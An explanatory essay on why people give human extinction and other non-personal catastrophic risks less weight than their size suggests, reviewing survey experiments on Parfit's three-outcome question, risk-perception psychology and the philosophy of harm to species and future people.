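# Why people discount catastrophic risks that are not personal, and whether species, populations and future people can be harmed

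## What is a non-personal risk, and what would it mean to discount one?

A non-personal risk is a danger that people judge as a threat to society, the species or later generations rather than to themselves. People seldom think of human extinction, nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a large part of the world the way they think of a tumour or an icy road, even though these dangers threaten everybody alive. The term describes how people judge the danger, since an asteroid large enough to end humanity would also kill those who see it as a threat to the species.

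Someone may call human extinction one of the worst things that could happen and agree that governments ought to prevent it, yet never donate to the cause, vote on it or worry about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports a milder form of this in five American and Chinese studies, where people wanted society to put far more into preventing extinction but still ranked it as one important issue among several. This is usually called discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight than its size and probability would suggest. The word covers at least four different things a person might be doing, and whether discounting is an error depends on which of them it is.

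### Four things that "discounting" can mean

A person may give extinction little weight because they think it improbable. A researcher can test this by asking them for a probability, then asking them to suppose a higher one and seeing whether they give prevention more priority. If they do, doubt about the likelihood was lowering the priority they gave it, and any mistake must be in their estimate. Sandman (2016), a consultant who has advised organisations on how to talk about risk for some forty years, suspects in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* that such mistakes are common. Sandman thinks that people exaggerate the odds of unlikely disasters, but that once a disaster is unlikely enough, they round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible".

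Somebody else might accept the probability but judge the outcome less bad than its size suggests. To test for this, researchers have to ask people to compare outcomes as if each were certain to happen. Schubert describes such experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and concludes that people by default judge outcomes by the immediate deaths. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when reminded of the long-term consequences, but a clear majority did so only when told that humanity, if it survived, would have an extraordinarily long and good future.

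Time discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it happens later. A clean test changes only the date, for example by comparing a gas leak that will kill a thousand people next year with an identical leak three centuries from now. This is difficult because participants may reasonably doubt that anyone can foresee a leak three hundred years ahead, or suspect that somebody will have fixed the pipe by then. Their answers would then reflect doubt about the leak's probability, even if they looked like indifference to the future.

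Some people care about a catastrophic risk but do nothing about it. Researchers can detect this only by measuring concern and action separately, and few have done so for extinction. In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute began a project, *The End of the World*, to survey how threatening people find extinction and, separately, what they intend to do about it. Sandman thinks people fail to act because they feel that their efforts would be futile and that they aren't responsible. He points out that any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but hardly anyone can list ways to avert a nuclear war. If he is right, giving people something to do that plainly works should increase action without changing concern. In the strict sense, such people have not discounted the outcome, because they give it full weight but see no useful way to act on their concern.

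Writers on extinction often group together different reasons why people neglect it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, quotes a list of reasons why humanity may fail to protect itself: people are poorly equipped to recognise such risks, politicians do not plan far beyond their own term, people may wrongly discount future lives, and an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying for prevention. All four may be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, better risk estimates would not lead a voter to act if they already believe the estimates but see no way to help.

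### A risk to all is also a risk to each

Human extinction is a risk to each person alive, so we can't explain why people discount it by saying that it is somebody else's problem. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in any given year. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying from it is also 1 in 10,000. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. This is a statistical average over many possible years, with extinction killing everybody in one year out of 10,000 and nobody in the rest.

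Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases an economic argument on this fact alone. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones supposes that the danger from AI might arrive within two decades, and $100,000 spread over that time is around 5% of GDP per head each year.

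That amount assumes the money would remove the whole risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones multiplies three numbers. The first is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which he puts at 0.01 or more. The second is the risk itself, 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption: $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. The product is 1.8%, so on this rough calculation it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP on prevention. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, a perspective Jones calls "selfish". Its weak point is the 0.01, which is a guess, and Jones grants that the right amount may be zero where the risk is low and spending barely reduces it. But people have a reason to want the risk lower even if they don't care about distant descendants or humanity in the abstract.

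Someone who cares only about their own survival can take the risk seriously, want it lowered, and still leave the work to others. Suppose a donation cuts the yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 by one millionth of its current level. Across 8 billion people, that saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, an excellent return on almost any donation. But the donor's own chance of dying that year falls by only 1 in 10 billion. Although each person bears the full risk, almost all the benefit of each person's effort goes to others.

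A large death toll also does not by itself make people dismiss a risk. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance, over a decade, of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. He argues that people tolerate the scattered deaths but are outraged by the threat to the neighbourhood, because catastrophes are more memorable and less familiar. Sandman is a consultant and reports no experiment to support this generalisation. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people neglect extinction simply because it is big and rare.

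### The car-crash comparison

In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) compared a shared risk with a familiar personal one. They wrote that an "extinction event" was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. This widely repeated statistic was the centrepiece of Robinson Meyer's Atlantic article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), and within days Geier (2016) repeated it in the Fortune article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*.

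The car crash figure in the comparison was sound. An American's chance of dying in a crash was 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The extinction figure, 0.1% or 1 in 1,000 a year, came from the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. At those rates, a given American is about nine times as likely to die in an extinction as in a car crash, so "more than five times" was cautious.

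But Stern had never estimated the risk of extinction. Sandman traces how the error arose. The Stern Review used the 0.1% as a modelling assumption to decide how much weight to give effects on future generations. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors wrote that the review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was defensible if misleading, but a full-page pull-quote in their report called it an "estimate", and Meyer repeated that. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the error, the Global Priorities Project, the group behind the report, acknowledged it in an erratum that linked to the critic. The Atlantic rewrote its text and added a correction, which misstated the number again, as .01. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, also reported that the team had to qualify its most startling statistic.

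A constant 0.1% annual chance of extinction would have been an odd estimate anyway, because it would give humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another ten thousand years.

The correction removes the evidence for the claim, but it is still true that if extinction is that likely, it threatens each person more than traffic does. The yearly risk of dying in a crash, 1 in 9,395, comes to about 1% over a century, so an American who puts the chance of extinction in the next hundred years above that is committed to thinking it a bigger threat to their own life than cars. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American put the chance at 5% for this century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is nearly five times the risk of dying in a crash. The respondents' answers therefore roughly imply the statistic that its publishers had to correct in 2016, though probably few of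 them have drawn the inference.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Some of the confusion in 2016 came from the phrase "extinction event". Extinction means that nobody is left, but the report was mostly about global catastrophic risks. The definition Gizmodo quoted covers events that kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage.

The average person's chance of dying in a catastrophe is the chance that it happens multiplied by the share of people it kills. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying in it is also 1 in 1,000. If it would kill a tenth of people, the average person's chance is 1 in 10,000, about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

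Meyer counts two catastrophes of the smaller kind in the past two thousand years: the Plague of Justinian in the 540s, which killed between 13% and 17% of humanity, and the Black Death. The Second World War killed about 3%. Extinction would require a further step. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides the path into three phases, in which a disaster starts, reaches global scale, and then reaches everyone, and humanity has a chance to stop it at each. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that a pathogen could kill a great many people but would be unlikely to kill everyone, because the immune system is such a broad defence. A high estimate for catastrophe therefore does not imply a high estimate for extinction, and if a survey question doesn't distinguish the two, some people will answer about one and some about the other.

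### What extinction takes away, and from whom

More is at stake than personal risk. If each of 8 billion people ran a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, as they might from accidents, the risk to each person and the expected toll of 800,000 would be the same as in the extinction case, but humanity would be in no danger. Jones (2025) gives a starker example in a set of slides. If AI would otherwise halve death rates, even a fairly risk-averse person who cares only about themselves would accept a 25% chance that it kills everyone, because they see dying from cancer and dying from AI as the same loss and care only about their total risk of death. Most readers will feel that this calculation leaves something out.

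Extinction involves three losses. The people alive at the time die. Humanity ends, and so does whatever belongs to the species or its civilisation more than to any one person, such as the achievements and culture mentioned in *How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman and Caviola, 2023). And the people who would have come later never live.

Early deaths, the end of humanity and the loss of future lives do not always occur together. If everyone alive became infertile and then lived to a comfortable old age, nobody would die early, but humanity would end and there would be no later generations. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be almost as deadly as extinction, but humanity might recover. People also seem to distinguish the end of humanity from the loss of future lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that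 participants preferred a small humanity that lasts a very long time to a larger, shorter-lived one, which suggests that they value humanity's continuation for reasons beyond the welfare it contains.

The estimated cost of human extinction depends greatly on which losses are counted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, first values extinction at $5 million for each living person, or $30 quadrillion for 6 billion people. Its alternative calculation values a year of one person's life at $129,000 and multiplies that by the population and by the number of years the Earth has left. The second total is larger if the Earth has at least 39 years left, and it has far more. Neither calculation includes a separate amount for the loss of humanity as such.

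Whether the losses are also *harms* is a further question. Harm is the setback of an interest, and an interest is a stake in how things go, such that whoever has it can be better or worse off. A tenant has an interest in the heating working in January, while the boiler has no interests even though it can break. A thief who takes a nurse's bicycle harms her because she needs it to get to work. Comparative harm is making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. An employer who owes a worker a £1,000 bonus and pays £500 has harmed him in this sense, because he has less money than he would have had if paid in full, even though he has more than he had the day before.

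People who die in an extinction fit these definitions as well as the victims of any other disaster. They had interests, and most of them would otherwise have lived on. It is harder to identify an interest that belongs to humanity as a whole. The species may have an interest in continuing beyond those of its members, or it may be more like the boiler, which can stop working without being worse off. If it is like the boiler, extinction has no victim beyond the people who die.

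On the comparative definition, an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they can't be worse off. This could mean that their absence is no loss to anyone, that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anybody, or that the comparative definition is too narrow.

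## How likely and how bad do people think human extinction would be?

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but not much worse than a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit predicted this in 1984, but nobody tested the prediction until 2019.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome was worse than the one before and asked which difference was greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

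If only the deaths count, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds 80 million. Parfit was thinking about how much time humanity might have left, which survivors of the smaller war could still have. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second.

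He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would mourn the achievements that humanity had not yet reached. Whether these people are right is a philosophical question, but a survey can show whether most people disagree with them.

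### Testing the prediction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran that survey, which was published in 2019. They first checked whether 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad, and 78% did. Asked how strongly it needs to be prevented, participants gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also leaned towards funding prevention ahead of areas such as education and health care.

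For the main experiment, the researchers changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that participants would find it believable that humanity could recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

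They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions:

- The plain version had the three outcomes and nothing else.
- In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterility version, 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, and nobody was killed.
- The reminder version asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing them all.
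- The utopia version said that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even after a catastrophe that killed 80%.

The team repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They gave only the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited the last group through social media and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

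| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, and about three quarters of the British participants and four fifths of the Americans did when they read the plain version.

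But people can disagree with Parfit and still give weight to humanity's survival. If every death is equally bad, the last 20% of deaths are worse than the first 80% only if the end of humanity is itself worse than the deaths of another 60% of everyone alive. Somebody who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would still side with the majority in the table. Most people disagreed with Parfit even though the researchers had made it easier to agree by using 80% instead of his original 99%.

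### Why the answers change

The zebra version tests whether feeling for the victims distracts people from the loss of the species. The researchers expected people to feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human, and so to notice more easily that one outcome leaves no zebras at all. They chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect people, whereas losing pigs or dogs would. The share who found extinction uniquely bad nearly doubled in both countries.

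People can see the difference between losing most of a species and losing all of it, but they apply that distinction less readily to humans. This could be because human deaths are so upsetting that people think of little else, as the researchers believe. It could also be habit, since conservation campaigns ask people to save the tiger as a species rather than individual tigers, and hardly anyone talks about humans that way. Even so, most participants thought that losing the first 80% of zebras was a greater loss than losing the remaining 20%.

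The sterility version helps to separate these explanations because the human species still dies out but nobody is killed. If grief for the dead were distracting people from the loss of humanity, the share should be higher in this version. Among the British it rose to 47%. Among Americans it rose from 19% to 29%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is imperfect because the sterility version still has victims, since many people would be heartbroken to learn they could never have children. And if everyone were sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it, so people could dread the 100% outcome for reasons unrelated to the survival of the species.

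The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, even though participants could have worked out everything in it for themselves. Many people evidently hadn't thought about what would follow the catastrophe. Some may also have guessed from the reminder that the researchers wanted them to base their answers on the long-term consequences.

The utopia version made recovery certain, made the future wonderful, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the experiments, Schubert (2018) called this a very strong manipulation and doubted that a milder one would persuade as many people. But there is also correlational evidence that expectations about the future matter. Among the first 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51.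 On average, the 183 expected the future to be about as good as the present. In another preliminary study that Schubert mentioned, people expected it to be slightly worse. Someone who expects more of the same, or a gradual decline, has less reason than Parfit to think that humanity would lose nearly everything by going extinct.

Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version of the question, without the utopia. This suggests that people's answers are connected with how they spend their lives, but it can't show which came first. Many of these participants had probably met Parfit's argument before, and the sample was small, with 24 of 28 people giving this answer.

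### Likelihood, priority and spending

Schubert's team asked how bad extinction would be, but not how likely people think it is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about both in five studies, four American and one Chinese, with 2,147 participants in total. Their paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, is the peer-reviewed version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity*.

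In the three surveys, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within a century, between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. When participants rated reasons for thinking it bad, those they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern more than the immediate victims, which seems inconsistent with the answers to Parfit's question. The most likely explanation is that reading a list of reasons prompts people to think about the future, much as Schubert's reminder did.

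The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China. The samples were small (185 and 143 people), so the gap could be due to chance. The American figure is close to the 6% median from a survey of 80 specialists that the researchers cite. About three quarters of participants in each survey put the chance at 1% or more.

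The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Most people thought extinction was fairly likely, but 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of its probability.

They still want much more done about it. The median American guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and thought it should spend 11%, which is over five times the share of income that Jones's "selfish" calculation supports. Few people have any feel for percentages of global income, so the ratio between the two answers is probably more informative than either number.

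When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them, extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. The standard deviation of its rankings was 2.73, higher than the roughly 2.29 expected if people had placed it at random, so many people must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

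### How far to trust the answers

A ranking makes people choose between problems, whereas a government can fund several at once. Someone might rank extinction sixth because they think it trivial, or because they think five other problems are more urgent but would fund all six. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the problems are. People can therefore rank extinction below homelessness and also want the world to spend five times as much on preventing it.

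Agree-or-disagree questions have the opposite fault, because people can agree without giving anything up. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But for 71%, the probability of extinction required to justify that priority was higher than their own estimate, which implies that it shouldn't be the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must therefore have given both answers.

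Wording affects answers about likelihood just as much. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 48% of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But when Coleman's team asked for a number, the median estimate for extinction from all causes was only 5%. In earlier surveys by Tonn and colleagues, a slight majority thought humanity would never die out, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. Those answers are compatible with the 5% estimate, since someone who sees a 1 in 20 chance of extinction this century will still expect humanity to outlast the century, but the 48% is much harder to reconcile with that estimate.

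Billet and colleagues report in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026) that about a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. Some of them mean a divine judgement that they look forward to, so they aren't necessarily predicting extinction. A median estimate of 5% is also consistent with a minority thinking extinction is much more likely, and some people clearly do, since the average American estimates in Coleman's surveys were 15% and 20%.

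Schubert's British participants and Coleman's American ones came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 35% of the British sample were women. In China, 59 of the 202 people recruited failed an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the matching American survey. Comparisons between Schubert's versions still have some value because he assigned people to them at random, but 23% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the British public who agree with Parfit.

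Schubert's percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order, which was 17% of the British participants who read the plain version and a third of the Oxford students who did. In his talk, Schubert attributed such answers to the odd responses that any online survey gets. Some may be sincere, since 7% of Americans told Coleman's team that extinction would be good. The pattern holds even if everyone left out is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, though the British figures fall to 19% for the plain version, between 38% and 40% for the zebra, sterility and reminder versions, and 67% for the utopia version.

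The paper also has some minor reporting errors. Its stated total of 2,507 participants doesn't match the samples it lists, and two test statistics for the British experiment don't match the counts. Recalculating from the counts makes both effects larger, so the conclusions stand.

The American and Oxford samples give Parfit's prediction some support beyond Britain, but they come from the same team using the same question, so a large independent test with a representative sample would be valuable. ORI calls the existing research "scanty" and plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on extinction, along with focus groups and interviews, in a project that runs until April 2028. Interviews would be especially useful because most people have never had to decide whether losing the last fifth of humanity matters more than losing the first four fifths, and some are probably making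 up their minds as they read the question. Schubert concluded that lay views on the badness of extinction may be rather unstable.

### Probability, badness, delay or inaction?

Improbability is one of four possible explanations for the low priority people give extinction, but it explains less than one might expect. People who put the chance at 5% have not rounded it down to zero, which is what Sandman suspected people do. They say extinction would be their highest priority if it were more likely, but two experiments by Coleman and colleagues cast doubt on this.

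In one experiment, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. By their own standards, more of them should have put extinction first. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, they favoured preventing extinction barely more than people who hadn't considered the city. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

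In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One exercise involved an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Most people learned the method, and the researchers told them to use it in the rest of the survey. The training didn't change their priorities, which averaged −0.69 with training and −0.68 without, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. If people gave extinction low priority because they thought it was unlikely, the lower estimates should have reduced its priority further. However, the training may also have made people give more weight to the stakes, cancelling out the effect of the lower estimates.

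Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. Priorities do seem to resist arguments, but they also seem to depend on what people were just thinking about. Participants who received neither the city nor the training intervention averaged 0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March, on the same scale and with the same five competing issues. In January, they had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it struck, and they gave their own estimate of the odds only afterwards. In March, they gave the estimate first. That may not fully explain the gap between the two surveys, which is about twelve times the largest effect of either intervention.

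The strongest evidence is that people underrate how bad extinction would be, if the loss of the future counts. Without prompting, they mostly compare the number of deaths. This is partly inattention, since a two-line reminder of the future changes many answers. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after reading it. They may have doubted that humanity would recover, doubted that its future would be much good, or thought that people who never live have lost nothing. Better information could correct only the first two beliefs.

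None of these experiments tests time discounting, because none compares the same disaster at different dates. Schubert's catastrophes all happen immediately, and Coleman's questions all concern roughly the next hundred years. People can overlook the distant future without deciding that it counts for less because it is distant.

The studies provide little evidence about inaction either, because no participant had the chance to donate, volunteer or vote. In Coleman's first survey, 92% of the Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In a later survey, participants rated how much different actors could achieve on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. That fits Sandman's idea that people care but feel their own efforts would be futile. Beliefs about who is in control also seem to matter for the policies people support. UBC Psychology's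 *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the announcement of Billet's study, reports that Americans who think the end is near and that humans are causing it were more supportive of extreme action. Those who think God controls the end were less willing to back preventive measures.

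## Why does a danger to everyone move people less than a danger to themselves?

People judge how serious a danger is for society separately from how likely it is to strike them, often using different evidence. Someone might believe from the news that burglary is a growing national problem, yet leave the back door unlocked because they have lived on the same street for twenty years without a break-in.

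People can be right that burglary is a bigger risk to society than to themselves, since some streets are safer than others. With extinction, the risk to society and the risk to each person are the same size, so judging them differently looks like a mistake. Psychologists have proposed several errors that could cause this difference. But people may also neglect a shared danger without misjudging its size, because their own effort makes almost no difference to it, or because they think the victims of other dangers have a stronger claim to protection.

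### Personal and societal judgements

Research on whether news reports change how people see risks used to give conflicting results. In 1984, Tyler and Cook suggested that this was because researchers had confused people's judgements about society with their judgements about their own risk. A report might persuade viewers that a problem is common or important without persuading them that it will happen to them. Tyler and Cook called this the impersonal impact hypothesis and tested it in three studies. The reports mainly changed people's judgements about society, not about their own risk.

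*The Influence of Communication on College Students' Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* describes considerable later support for the hypothesis and suggests an explanation. During an epidemic, the news reports national totals of cases and deaths. People can use these to judge how common infection is, but a student can't tell from them how likely she is to catch it in her own town.

Nobody has experienced human extinction, so almost everything people know about it comes from news, books and films. If Tyler and Cook are right, people will therefore tend to see extinction as a problem for society and hardly as a danger to themselves.

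A survey taken after the September 11 attacks gives some evidence that people judge the risk to themselves separately from the risk to others. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports that 973 Americans were asked in November 2001 how likely they were to experience events such as being hurt in a terrorist attack, and then how likely the average American was. People living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates of their own risk from terrorism than people living further away, but distance made no difference to their estimates for the average American. The effect of distance on people's estimates of their own risk was weak, with a correlation of about 0.1, and came mostly from white men.

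Other studies fit the hypothesis less well. *The role of personal experience and media exposure* (Wang, 2018) surveyed 572 Americans about global warming. Those who followed the news more did not judge it a greater danger to society, although the hypothesis implies they would. Personal experience predicted judgements of danger both to society and to oneself.

*Analyzing the Existence and Relation of Optimistic Bias and First-Person Perception* (Rogers, Wallner and colleagues, 2017) studied an "impersonal risk", a threat to nature that affects people only indirectly. The paper gives species loss as an example, but its survey was about a moth whose larvae turn the leaves of horse chestnut trees brown. The survey asked 479 people in 12 German cities to rate the moth's threat to their neighbourhood and to Germany from 1 to 5, before and after they read an article about it. The average rating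 rose by 0.37 for the neighbourhood and 0.22 for Germany, whereas the impersonal impact hypothesis would predict a larger rise for Germany. But the ratings for Germany started higher and had less room to rise, and a moth in the neighbourhood's trees isn't a danger to the people who live there.

The medium people get their information from may also matter. *Exploring How Media Influence Preventive Behavior and Excessive Preventive Intention* describes a rival view, the distinct impact hypothesis, in which different types of media have different effects. If so, a film about an asteroid might make people feel personally threatened even if a news report doesn't.

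The two judgements may also affect different behaviour. In Wang's survey, people who thought global warming was dangerous for society were more likely to support policies against it, but people who thought it was dangerous for themselves were not. A sense of personal danger may matter more for what people do themselves. Kirby-Straker (2014) argues in *Scene Matters* that people are hard to move to act against environmental risks because they tend to see these risks as threats to nature or to distant strangers. If the same is true of extinction, a low sense of personal danger would explain why few people do anything about it, but not why they rank it below other problems when asked what society should do.

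### Unrealistic optimism

People tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others like them. The psychologist Neil Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism in 1980, and hundreds of later studies found the same pattern. In the survey by Fischhoff and colleagues, people on average rated their own risk as lower than the average American's.

These estimates can't all be right, because a representative sample's estimates of their own risk should average out to the risk they assign to the average American. Their estimates for themselves were lower, so people were either underestimating their own risk or exaggerating everyone else's.

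But a gap like this is not always an error. Before reading anything, people in the moth study rated Germany 3.50 on average and their own neighbourhood 2.97. Rogers and colleagues call the difference optimistic bias, but the moth is more likely to be somewhere in Germany than in any one neighbourhood. People also seemed to take account of what they could see. The gap was half as large in cities where the moth had damaged many trees as in cities where it had damaged few.

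Unrealistic optimism could explain why people neglect catastrophes that leave survivors. If a pandemic would kill half of humanity, an optimist can expect to be in the other half. Extinction kills everyone, so an optimist can only hope that it won't happen, and should then be just as hopeful for everybody else. Researchers could test this by asking one group to rate their own and other people's risk of dying in a disaster that kills half of humanity, and another group to do the same for one that kills everybody. If unrealistic optimism works by letting people picture themselves among the survivors, the second group should rate the two risks equally.

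### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works because we come across common things more often. But nobody can remember humans going extinct, so anyone who relied on this shortcut alone would think human extinction close to impossible. Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that research on such errors is highly relevant to assessing global catastrophic risks.

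Some of the best-known evidence for availability is weaker than it used to look. In 1978, a team led by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how many people die each year from each of about 40 causes. Researchers came to believe that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as fires and murders, because the news covers them heavily, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes. Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes a reanalysis that Thorsten Pachur published in 2024. He confirmed that the news gives dramatic deaths too much coverage, but in two more recent studies he found no general tendency to overestimate them. People's estimates depended much more on how many people they knew who had died of each cause.

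Pachur's result is still compatible with availability if people draw examples from their own lives. It is harder to reconcile with the impersonal impact hypothesis, because personal experience influenced people's estimates of how many die of something more than the news did, even though that is a question about society.

The median American in Coleman's survey put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, close to the specialists' 6%. On either version of availability, people should give it a tiny probability, because nobody knows anyone who has died that way. Perhaps people count films, or near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, as examples. But a lack of examples doesn't seem to have made their estimates much lower than those of specialists.

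### Feeling and dread

People also judge risks by how they feel about them, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. If they like a technology, they tend to think it is useful and safe. Sandman, in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, observes that people who see no benefit in genetically modified food readily imagine it going terribly wrong, while diabetics who depend on genetically modified insulin dismiss the idea that it could be dangerous. In his experience, people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, not the other way round.

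In an experiment reported in *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception* (1996), viewers watched news stories about food poisoning and handgun violence that showed no victims, calm victims or very emotional victims. The very emotional victims made the problems seem more severe. Journalists cannot interview the victims of a future extinction, so people may feel little about it, even without the numbing effect of large numbers.

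But judging by feeling could just as easily make people fear extinction more than other dangers. In 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research showing that people most fear dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. They also tend to fear dangers that are poorly understood because they are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. This helps explain why college students in a 1979 study, described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Fearful Confusion*, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 technologies and activities. Specialists ranked it 20th, below riding a bicycle.

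An engineered virus that could kill everyone has nearly all of these features. If dread and unfamiliarity were all that mattered, it should frighten people more than almost anything else. To find out whether it does, we need to compare how much people fear extinction risks with how much they fear many other dangers.

### Which dangers Americans want their government to reduce

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman made such a comparison for 100 risks, including cancer, hernias and alien invasion. He showed 3,000 Americans two risks at a time and asked them, for example, which killed more Americans last year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, or which the federal government should spend more money to reduce. Each person answered 60 such questions, and Friedman scored each risk by how often people chose it.

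His respondents were well informed. They chose the deadlier risk 72% of the time, and their combined answers had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual number of deaths. But they gave this knowledge little weight when deciding where the money should go. A risk that won 10 percentage points more comparisons on unfairness than an otherwise similar risk won about 4 points more on spending. The same lead on government responsibility corresponded to about 3 points, and on harm to about 1 point. Terrorism came third for spending and car accidents came 48th, although people knew that terrorism killed relatively few Americans and car accidents killed a great many.

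The table shows how some of the risks ranked, with 1 as the highest of the 100.

| Risk | Spending priority | Worry | Deaths last year | Harm in a disastrous year | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 2 | 51 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 9 | 85 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 7 | 98 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
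| Pandemics | 37 | 23 | 82 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Climate change | 38 | 46 | 89 | 61 | 78 | 28 |
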